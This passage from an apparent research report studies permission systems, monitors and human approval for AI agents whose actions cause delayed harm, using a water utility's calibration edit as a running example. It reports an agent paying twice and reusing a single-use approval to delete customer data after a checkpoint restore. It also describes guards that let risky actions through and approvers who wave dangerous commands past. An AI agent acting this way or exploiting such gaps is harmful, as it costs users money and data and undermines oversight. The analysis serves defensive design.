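Restoring an earlier checkpoint can cause new harm, because the agent forgets what it has done since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then requests a receipt from a service Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent program restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. Banks guard against repeated requests by checking a reference number, but the agent makes up a new number the second time, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

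In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. In another test, the agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete a customer's data. After a restore, it had the approval again and used it to delete a different customer's data. Reusing the approval worked both times when the server checked only that it was genuine, and failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

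As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that survives the restore. A small model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier one, the system returns the old result instead of running the call again. If the call differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, the system blocks it until the user explicitly starts a new branch. They had not yet tested this system.

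If the utility restored its agent's state from the morning of day 0, the interval would still be 90 days, and the agent would have no record of the change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems, including Cordon and ACRFence, and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

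Outside systems could make recovery easier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that they should accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it to every system they call, and be able to reverse every change that carries it. The scheduling software could then restore both cancelled calibrations with one command, but it could not undo the drift in the analyser, which carries no identifier.

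*Tracking State Footprints* also raises the possibility of tentative changes that expire and cancel themselves. This would work well for the calibration edit. Suppose the 90-day interval lapses on day 25 unless the process engineer confirms it. If everyone forgets, the interval returns to 30 days and the scheduling software issues the next calibration on time. Nobody has to predict the harm, or even notice the edit. But the engineer may confirm it without thinking, and a long-running job could lose changes it still needs.

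### The value of waiting

Delays have drawbacks, so the utility needs some way to decide when to delay an action. Economists worked out the basic argument in 1974 for decisions about nature. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land when the development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. If the government waits, it can still choose either the forest or the road later, because only building the road is irreversible.

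Suppose an action brings a gain of 10 and has a 2% chance of also causing a loss of 200. Waiting causes a loss of 1 and reveals whether the action is dangerous.

| Choice | Harmless (98%) | Dangerous (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 − 200 = −190 | 6 |
| Wait, then act only if harmless | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 | 8.8 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A permission system that checks only whether an action does more good than harm on average would approve this one, since 6 is more than zero. Waiting is still better, because it keeps nearly all of the gain and avoids the loss. Henry proved that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

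With p for the probability of harm, L for the loss, g for the gain and c for the cost of waiting, it is better to wait if

c < p × (L − g)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02 × 190 = 3.8. Economists call this the quasi-option value, and it is the largest loss from waiting that anyone should accept to find out the truth before acting. If waiting meant a loss of 5, it would be better to act at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher meant irreversibility to count against an action, not to rule it out. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same rule for companies, which should invest now only when deferring the investment costs more than the expected information is worth.

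The formula requires only a rough estimate of the probability of harm, though supporters of limits say nobody can estimate it. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.5%. Judging whether a risk is above or below 0.5% is easier than judging whether it is 2% or 4%, but for the calibration edit even the first judgment would be hard without knowing about the controller.

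### When waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. If waiting exposes a dangerous action only with probability q, the expected value of waiting is

6 + 3.8 × q − 1

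This is more than 6 only if q is above about 26%. If we learn nothing during the hold, holding is worth 5, which is worse than acting immediately.

An automatic 24-hour hold on the calibration edit would probably be of this kind. The analyser is still accurate on day 1, and the first cancelled job is weeks away. The hold becomes useful if the permission system also sends the process engineer a question, such as what relies on this analyser. The engineer can answer in a minute, and the answer may be enough to decide whether to allow the edit.

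Sometimes waiting is harmful. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where delay may avoid wasted spending but allows more warming, which is also hard to reverse. The utility should likewise not delay an agent's request for an urgent repair to a chlorine pump. If nobody answers an approval request in time, AWS recommends passing it to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a request to lengthen the calibration interval, the safe default is to keep it at 30 days, but for the pump it is to send the technician.

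People can get some information only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company off the coast of California, which may have to drill a well to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. This strengthens the case for some drilling, though not necessarily for developing a whole oilfield. They thought such cases were less common than they seem, because people can often learn the same things through separate research. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest.

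The utility can find out which analysers control dosing by asking. But if technicians have always calibrated this analyser every 30 days, their records only show how far it drifts in that time. The drift may not be steady, so tripling the 30-day error could give a badly wrong estimate for 90 days. The safest way to find out would be to connect a spare analyser to the same water, with no controller relying on it, and leave it uncalibrated for 90 days. A utility without a spare has to try the longer interval on an analyser in use.

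### One analyser first

A trial of the longer interval could work like this:

1. The engineer picks one analyser, preferably one that only monitors the water. The agent changes its interval and leaves the others at 30 days.
2. Staff compare its reading with a hand-taken sample every week. The agent has no permission to change or postpone these samples.
3. If the two values differ by more than the allowed margin, a technician calibrates the analyser at once and the interval goes back to 30 days.
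4. If the analyser stays accurate for the full 90 days, the agent may extend the change to more analysers.

The trial has to last 90 days because the drift is usually greatest just before the next calibration. A two-week trial would look like a success but provide almost no evidence. In general, a trial has to last as long as the harm takes to appear. If nobody knows how long that is, there may be no point at which it is safe to stop monitoring.

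Success on one analyser is also weak evidence about the others. If 30% of them would drift too far in 90 days, a trial on one analyser chosen at random has a 70% chance of missing the problem. With ten analysers, the chance that all stay accurate falls to about 3% if they drift independently. It is therefore worthwhile for the utility to extend the trial to about ten analysers before changing the rest.

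Expanding in stages is slow. If the utility has 40 analysers and moves from one to ten and then to all 40, with 90 days at each of the first two stages, it takes 180 days to reach them all. Until an analyser moves to the longer calibration interval, it needs two extra calibrations every 90 days.

| Period | Analysers on 90 days | Calibrations saved | Saved if all 40 had changed on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
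| Days 0 to 90 | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| Days 90 to 180 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

Caution adds 138 calibrations to the utility's work over six months, or about four weeks of one technician's time at an hour each. The weekly samples add more work unless staff already collect them. The extra work seems reasonable if it keeps the water from getting too little chlorine, though the manager who asked for a shorter backlog may be unhappy with it.

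Holds can delay work much less if the actions don't depend on one another. If an agent proposes 300 changes and all of them wait overnight, the work finishes one day late rather than 300 days late. But if a coding agent needs the result of each command before choosing the next, the delays add up, and a one-minute hold on each of 300 commands would add five hours.

Putting all 300 changes through a 90-day trial would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because most of them concern things like repainting a door. Somebody still has to decide which changes need a trial, which is a form of rating, though it can be fairly crude. A rule that requires a trial for any longer calibration interval depends only on which field the agent is changing, and it would catch the dangerous edit even if its author had never heard of the dosing controller.

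## Can late harm be forecast, or learned from experience?

A rule that requires a trial for every longer calibration interval needs no forecast, but it delays many harmless changes. The water utility could allow those immediately if a model could forecast which changes are dangerous, or if the permission system could learn this from past changes.

People who build forecasting guards think a model can forecast late harm, and they report large gains. Those who prefer limits or a HAZOP study doubt it, because such harm depends on facts about the plant that the model usually lacks. Most tests of these guards only compared how often the agent did harm with and without the guard, which doesn't show whether the forecasts were any good. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues examined the forecasts and what agents did with them.

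### Effects on safety and on the task

Zhao and colleagues used four models as agents, and each model also made its own forecasts. The agents worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital office work with rules about tools, records and private information, and IS-Bench has household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, software checked a forecast for every eligible action and blocked actions that looked too risky. The table gives the results in that order (none / optional / enforced).

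| Agent | Safety score, office work | Task completion score, office work | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

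Enforced forecasts made all four agents safer at office work, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but GLM and GPT also completed noticeably less of the work. In the household tasks, enforcement helped only Gemini and made GLM clearly worse. Compared with using no forecasts, enforcement took about six times as many tokens in office work and three times as many in the household tasks.

Optional forecasts were much less useful. Agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs. In office work they usually changed their action afterwards, but no agent's recorded rate of turning unsafe actions into safe ones exceeded 20%. The pattern was the same when a different model made the forecasts for Qwen, so the problem is not just that a model is bad at checking itself.

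### Accuracy over the next few actions

Zhao and colleagues also had seven models forecast risk from recorded runs. Each model saw the run so far and the proposed action, then judged whether the action at a given step would be risky. Step one was the proposed action itself, and the forecasts went up to step six in office work and step three in household work.

Overall accuracy often fell little at later steps, even though the miss rate rose sharply after the first step. This is possible because most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky and a model calls all 100 safe, it is right 95% of the time but misses every risky one. Some models partly recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly stable miss rate when it judged the later step directly.

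The test is harder than forecasting late harm in one respect, because the model has to predict what the agent will do next before judging whether it is risky. Judging the calibration edit doesn't require that prediction, but it does require forecasting the plant nine weeks ahead, which the test doesn't cover. The results are a good reason not to assume that a guard that does well on the next step will also do well at long range, but they don't show that a nine-week forecast is impossible.

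### Whether agents use what the forecasts say

Even an accurate forecast helps only if the agent or the permission system uses it properly. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed the feedback that agents received under enforcement. These are some of the office results for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
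| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Verdict and advice reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues seem partly right to conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of the forecasts. They replaced the forecaster's explanation with unrelated text but kept its verdict, so the software could still block the same kinds of action. The safety gain may have come from that verdict. But agents completed fewer tasks, which suggests that they needed the explanation to find another way to do the task. Gemini became both less safe and less productive without proper explanations, so it was probably using them.

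The reversed forecasts probably led to the highest safety score only because the agent got so little done.

A guard can correctly block an action and then allow it while the danger remains. In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The guard let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

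Better forecasts alone would not necessarily fix this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out moves in an exact copy of a game or simulated robot task before making them for real. Most models did slightly worse on average when they had the copy, and forcing them to use it brought no consistent gain. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better. Still, having software enforce a forecast is safer than showing it to the agent and relying on the agent to act on it.

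### Whether the two sides measured the same thing

SafePred, Vanguard and DreamGuard report large reductions in harm. Zhao and colleagues modelled their enforced condition on SafePred, and it also made every agent safer at office work, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. The three papers measured how often agents did harm with the whole guard in place, while Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the forecasts were right and whether they caused the improvement.

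Data from Vanguard's own makers also show that its forecasts get worse the further off the harm is. When Xiong and colleagues let Vanguard read only the first three quarters of each LPS-Bench run, the share of tasks that ended in harm doubled to 15.1%. With only the first half, the share was 27.9%. With only the first quarter, Vanguard did worse than Qwen3Guard, which makes no forecasts.

The gains also don't always carry over to new tests. *DreamGuard* reports that SafePred caught only 37% of the dangerous runs in the SafetyDrift data and raised false alarms on 44% of the safe ones. This result deserves some caution because DreamGuard is a competing method and the sample was small. But DreamGuard's own warnings also came later outside its training data, an average of 0.6 steps before the hazard on a security benchmark, compared with 3.6 steps on SafetyDrift, where it was trained.

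Neither side measured harm that arrives after the agent has finished. Even in the tasks that Chen, Liao and colleagues classed as long-term, a model judged the finished run against written policies, and no late harm had time to occur. Other tests have the same limit. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authority, stops each run after five minutes or 35 turns and acknowledges that it may miss failures that emerge over days.

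### Safety awareness in long plans

*LPS-Bench*, from February 2026, tests whether an agent notices risks while it carries out a long plan. It has 570 cases based on 65 scenarios, with simulated tools that return prepared replies. A judge model reads the whole run and applies a criterion written for that case, so one risky step can fail a run even if the final result looks fine. Two people checked 216 runs, and the judge matched them on 202 of the 210 runs where they agreed.

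Four of the nine kinds of risk come from ordinary requests, with no malicious user. The table shows how often 13 agents handled them safely, leaving out runs that failed for technical reasons.

| Risk | Average | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at something the request leaves unclear | 7% | 26% (GPT-5.1) |
| Overlooking how one task depends on another | 29% | 62% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Following the words and ignoring the obvious intent | 38% | 71% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
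| Wasting money or resources through poor planning | 41% | 96% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |

In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with the card used last time. The agent has no list of the product leads and finds three saved cards, so it should ask before booking. Telling the models to pause when a request was unclear helped only a little, and inconsistently. They did worse on vague requests than on any of the five kinds of attack, though they date from 2025 or earlier and newer models are probably better.

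In the calibration edit, a request to reduce the backlog doesn't specify whether the agent may postpone calibrations. If the agent asked, a supervisor who knows the plant could refuse without anyone having to forecast the harm.

But LPS-Bench can't show whether an agent would foresee the harm to the water. The judge would mark the edit as unsafe only if whoever created the case knew about the dosing controller and wrote the criterion accordingly.

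### What 300 harmless actions prove

The permission system could instead learn from its own record. If an agent has made 300 changes of a certain kind and nobody has seen any harm, it seems reasonable to stop asking for approval.

Suppose each change independently has the same probability p of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm in 300 changes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

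(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The harm rate could still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of actions gives roughly this figure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

At a rate of 1%, the next 300 changes would still include three harmful ones on average. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 changes without harm. An agent's errors can also come in batches, so 40 similar changes may provide little more evidence than one.

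### How delay corrupts the record

The calculation assumes that any harm would have shown by now. Advertisers have a similar problem, because somebody may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) explains that a click that will lead to a purchase is wrongly labelled as unsuccessful if the purchase hasn't happened yet. A permission system makes the same mistake if it treats an action as harmless because no harm has appeared so far.

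Suppose harms take 90 days on average to surface and the delays are exponentially distributed, which means that a harm still hidden is equally likely to surface on any given day. After t days, the share of harms that would have surfaced is

q = 1 − e^(−t/90)

If the utility has watched each change for 30 days, q = 1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.283, or 28%. The chance that a change causes harm and that the harm has already surfaced is now 0.283p, so the bound comes from

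(1 − 0.283p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.0099 / 0.283 ≈ 0.035

The bound has risen from about 1% to about 3.5%. The 300 changes provide only as much evidence as 85 changes with known outcomes.

| Days the utility has watched each change | Harms that would have surfaced | Equivalent number of changes with known outcomes | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 22 | 13% |
| 30 | 28% | 85 | 3.5% |
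| 90 | 63% | 190 | 1.6% |
| 180 | 86% | 259 | 1.1% |
| 270 | 95% | 285 | 1.0% |

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves a related result for programs that learn to classify from late labels. If the delay has nothing to do with the label, the size of the useful sample is proportional to the number of labels that arrive in time. If the two are related, the missing cases can also mislead the learner. The two are more likely to be related here, because harm eventually surfaces, while no event ever shows that an action was harmless.

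The 90-day average is a guess, and a clean record provides no way to check it. If the true average were a year, the bound after 30 days would be about 13%. The exponential distribution is also questionable. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) criticises it as a strong assumption that may not fit real delays in advertising. It doesn't fit the calibration edit, which can't do harm before about week nine, so 300 clean entries after 30 days would put no upper limit on that harm.

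Delay also makes slow dangers look safer than quick ones. Suppose 2% of deletions and 2% of interval changes do harm, which appears within a day for deletions but takes 90 days on average for interval changes. Thirty days after 1,000 of each, the record would contain about 20 harmful deletions and six harmful interval changes. A system that learned from this record would restrict deletions more than interval changes, although both are equally likely to do harm.

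### Getting evidence sooner

One partial remedy is to treat a case without a result as unlabelled instead of negative. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes this approach for advertising. It avoids the false negative label, but the evidence is still missing.

Checking some changes early adds evidence. In Gaikwad's analysis, learning the true label of a randomly chosen case adds roughly one full observation. If an engineer thoroughly investigates 60 of the 300 changes on day 30 and finds them all harmless, the bound falls from 3.5% to about 2.3%. The engineer has to choose the changes at random, because checking only the suspicious ones gives little information about the rest. The investigation also has to establish what relies on each record, since confirming that the software saved the right number would add no evidence.

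The best argument for learning from experience is that people can learn from warning signs instead of harms. Weekly samples for ten analysers would provide about 130 comparisons in 90 days, enough to learn a good deal about drift without anyone falling ill. But somebody has to know to measure drift, which is the sort of thing a HAZOP study or STPA identifies.

### Harm that nobody traces to the action

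Late harm may also surface without anyone connecting it to the agent. If people trace a share r of the surfaced harms back to the right action, the equation becomes

(1 − q × r × p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

With q at 28%, the bound is about 7% if half of the harms are traced and about 35% if one in ten is. Waiting doesn't solve this problem, because even after every harm has surfaced, the bound with one in ten traced is still about 10%. A longer record may make things worse, since the observed harm rate settles at a tenth of the true rate and looks more and more reliable.

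Tracing could easily fail in the water example. Around day 70, a few customers have stomach illnesses, and their doctors may never suspect the water. If somebody investigates, they find an analyser that reads too high but nothing broken. The 90-day interval looks like an ordinary setting unless the investigators ask who changed it and when. A log that links every change to the agent's task and keeps the old value would make the cause much easier to trace.

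If the investigators wrongly blame a technician's last visit, the record mislabels both that harmless visit and the dangerous edit. Some harms have no single cause. If the agent also made manual sampling less frequent, either change might have been harmless without the other, so a record with one label per action can't represent what happened.

The utility can compare groups instead of tracing individual harms. In a staged trial, it could randomly choose which analysers get the longer interval and compare their drift with that of the others. This should work for drift, which is common and easy to measure, but illness is so rare that the utility would need far more analysers than it owns to detect a difference.

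### A test that would settle the matter

To find out whether models can forecast late harm, researchers need tests in which the harm occurs after the agent's session ends. The forecaster also needs the data that a plant or firm really has. Such a test could work like this:

1. Researchers build a simulated plant with scheduling software, equipment, staff and the usual records.
2. An agent proposes an action, and the forecaster estimates the probability of harm within one, seven, 30 and 90 days.
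3. The simulation continues for 180 days after the session, once with the action and once without it. Only the additional harm counts.
4. Each dangerous action has a harmless twin, such as the same edit to an analyser that controls nothing.
5. The forecaster does the test with and without the plant's records, and researchers report its miss rate and false-alarm rate at each horizon.

Including the twins prevents a guard from scoring well by blocking everything. To reliably distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%, researchers would need about 60 dangerous actions for each guard at each horizon. Four horizons would require 240 dangerous actions and 240 twins, fewer cases than LPS-Bench already has. Researchers should also test a simple rule for comparison, such as sending every longer calibration interval to an engineer.

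If a forecaster with the plant's records missed few dangers at 90 days, its supporters would be right, and the remaining problem would be getting it the data. If it missed many, the utility would do better to spend its money on limits and prior analysis.

A simulation contains only the dependencies that its designers thought of, so it would probably overstate how well a model can forecast harm. Researchers could also take a real utility's past maintenance changes, hide what happened afterwards, and ask the model to predict the consequences. But if nobody had traced a later harm to the change that caused it, a correct warning would be scored as a false alarm.

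## Does a person in the chain make an action safer?

Many rating schemes treat an action as less dangerous if a person has to approve it or carry it out. Supporters of these schemes point out that staff often know things about a plant that nobody has written down. Sceptics reply that people approve requests out of habit and do whatever is on the schedule. An organisation may prefer to rely on people until somebody shows that models can forecast late harm.

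A person in the chain may approve the agent's action or carry out the instruction or schedule it produces. An approver sees the action before it runs and can stop it, but may know little about the equipment. An executor may know the equipment well, but sees only the resulting instruction or schedule, sometimes weeks later. Studies of one role are therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Software that acts and software that advises

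The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has detailed rules on how much a person's involvement should count toward safety. The current version was amended in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

Engineers who follow the standard rate most hazards by severity and probability. For software, they replace probability with one of five categories for how much control the software has over dangerous equipment, because past data can't show how often a new program will fail.

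| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and step in before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard |
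| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no operator has to act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor provides safety-significant information |

Software that only informs a decision usually ranks below software that acts alone, but involving a person isn't enough to lower the rank. A program that displays an urgent warning is in category 2, along with programs that control the equipment directly, because a wrong or late warning leads to an accident. Category 3 requires both a person and independent safeguards.

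Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the worst plausible accident to get a criticality index, where 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" covers deaths or losses of at least $10 million, while "critical" includes an accident that could hospitalise three or more people. The index sets how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. An index of 1 requires them to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test its safety in depth. An index of 4 requires only safety tests, and an index of 5 requires nothing further.

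If a mistake could kill someone, changing the software from acting alone to informing an operator moves the index from 1 to 3. Engineers then no longer have to analyse the design and code, but they still have to analyse the requirements and architecture and test in depth.

### Rating the calibration edit

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) lists the steps for applying the categories, which are to start with a hazard and its severity, work out how much control the software has over the hazard, and look up the index. For the calibration edit, the hazard is water with too little chlorine. It could kill a vulnerable customer, so its severity is catastrophic, although a less pessimistic rater might choose critical.

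The control category is harder, because it depends on what the rater knows about the plant.

| What the rater believes | Category | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only edits office records | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The schedule is advice to technicians | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Technicians complete each command, and several independent safeguards would catch a mistake | 3 | 2 | 3 |
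| The edit affects dosing through the controller, but weekly hand-taken samples leave time to step in | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The edit affects dosing, and no working check is independent of the analyser | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the original example, the last row is correct because the low-chlorine alarm relies on the analyser that has drifted and the utility neglects its samples. But a rater who looks at the chain from the agent to the scheduling software to the technicians would probably choose category 4, since the technicians seem to make the final decision.

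Category 4 doesn't apply here because it covers software whose information an operator may use but doesn't have to act on to avoid an accident. In the example, somebody has to calibrate the analyser to avoid one, and the edit removes the job that would have prompted them to do it.

Under the standard, engineers rate a function of the software at the design stage rather than each call, so the rating would apply to the agent's tool for changing intervals. They should also reconsider the categories of older software when they add it to a larger system. The maintenance software may have deserved a low rating while a planner who knew the plant made every change. The agent has replaced that planner, who was a safeguard nobody had listed.

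### The same logic in medicine

Regulators of medical software use similar categories. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from IMDRF, a forum of national regulators, categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for. Category IV has the highest impact.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
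| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that analyses brain images to decide how to treat a stroke is in category IV, while software that estimates someone's risk of a future stroke to help plan prevention is in category II.

The forum also considers who the person is. If lay people use the software for a serious condition without specialist support, the forum classes it as software for a critical condition. A utility could do the same with its staff, and treat a contractor on a first visit as less of a safeguard than an engineer who has run the works for ten years.

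This scheme is less suitable for late harm in one respect: software counts as merely "informing" care if its output doesn't trigger an immediate or near-term action. By analogy, an edit to a maintenance schedule would fall into the lowest column because technicians won't miss the first calibration for 30 days, even though the delay doesn't make the edit less harmful.

IMDRF's later guidance, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), covers indirect and distant harm. Its questions include whether the user has time to review the basis for an output, whether frequent alerts may dull the user's attention, and whether a wrong output could lead to the patient being harmed later.

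IMDRF's worked example is a program that searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early stage of diabetes. A clinician reviews everyone the program flags and decides on further tests, but never hears about the patients it doesn't flag. A patient the program misses may be harmed much later. IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low, since ordinary care gives doctors other chances to notice the condition.

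The cancelled calibrations work the same way. A competent person is in the chain but sees only what the software puts on the list.

The US Food and Drug Administration sets conditions for relying on a clinician's judgement. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some software that recommends a treatment is not regulated as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The clinician needs a plain explanation of the method and its data, and a warning about missing or corrupted inputs. The clinician also needs time to think, so a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours is not.

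Because the calibration edit would cause harm late, an engineer has weeks to review it, which is ample time. This is a good argument for involving people. But an approver who sees only an asset number and the figure 90 doesn't have enough information to judge the edit.

### When a human response counts as a protection layer

Chemical companies face the same question when they count protection layers, the safeguards that can each stop an accident alone. Some don't count a human response, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate and to measure at a site, as *LOPA and Human Factors* explains. Others count it if it meets certain conditions. *Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012) lists four: the response must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable.

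Process Improvement Institute (2011) says that an analyst judging whether a person's response is dependable should ask how many other tasks compete for the person's attention, how many people the response involves, and whether it needs judgement or calculation. The person also needs enough time and must be physically able to do the job. Most single steps in a chemical plant are simple, but operators are almost always busy with something else when an alarm sounds.

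A worked example from Process Improvement Institute (2026) shows how strict the independence requirement is. Operators feed pumps from large spherical tanks and must switch tanks before one runs low. The accident scenario starts when they fail to switch in time. The ordinary level gauge and its alarm don't count as a safeguard, because the operators were already relying on that gauge when they made the mistake. A separate alarm in the plant's safety system does count, since it leaves more than 60 minutes to switch.

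The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* recommends that analysts usually count only one alarm per event, even if there are two, because the same operator responds to both at the same screen. A separate alarm in the field, answered by a second person, can be an exception.

These conditions give quite different answers for different people at the water utility.

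| Person | What they would have to do | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who approves the agent's changes | Realise from a short prompt that 90 days is too long for this analyser | Very little |
| Technician who follows the schedule | Notice that a job is missing | None |
| Process engineer, asked what relies on this analyser | Look it up and answer | Some, if such questions are rare |
| Technician who takes the weekly sample | Compare two numbers and report a difference | Some, if the agent can't change the sampling job |

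The people who count as making the action safer have a specific task and a source of information other than the agent. The supervisor has neither, although an organisation chart would show the supervisor as the human control on the agent.

### What approvers do

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

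The difference between the 97% for prompts and the 39% for plans suggests that people read plans more closely. A plan explains what the agent intends to do and why, and people see it before the work starts, while a prompt shows one command out of dozens or hundreds in a day. The 97% doesn't show that people are careless, because a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch danger.

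Many users also turn off approval for some or all actions. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic ran an experiment through a research vendor to find out whether approvers notice danger. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

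The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The rest of the table can be calculated from the reported overlap between the two.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

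Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, so the person wasn't an independent check.

The experiment has several limits:

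- Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and chose what to test and publish.
- The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a mistake cost them nothing. People guarding their own live database may be more careful.
- Anthropic didn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.
- Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the decline.

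Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these limits to fully explain. The gap is good evidence that routine prompts are a poor safeguard, at least for people with little at stake.

The experiment is less informative about late harm because its danger was immediate and visible in the command, so a tester only had to read it. A supervisor can read "set interval to 90" carefully and still approve it. For edits of this kind, a tired approver who knows about the dosing controller may do better than an alert one who doesn't.

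An inattentive approver would not bring the utility in the earlier calculation close to its target. With a working alarm and a weekly sample, the utility expected 0.005 accidents a year, 50 times its target. An approver who misses 86% of dangerous edits would lower that to 0.0043, still 43 times the target.

Human review may still be useful for a few important changes. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it acknowledged that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The utility could try to get its engineer to review that carefully by sending ten requests instead of 300, each written as a short plan like this: "Calibrate analyser 12 every 90 days instead of 30, to shorten the backlog. This cancels two calibrations. The record doesn't show what relies on the reading."

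### What executors can catch

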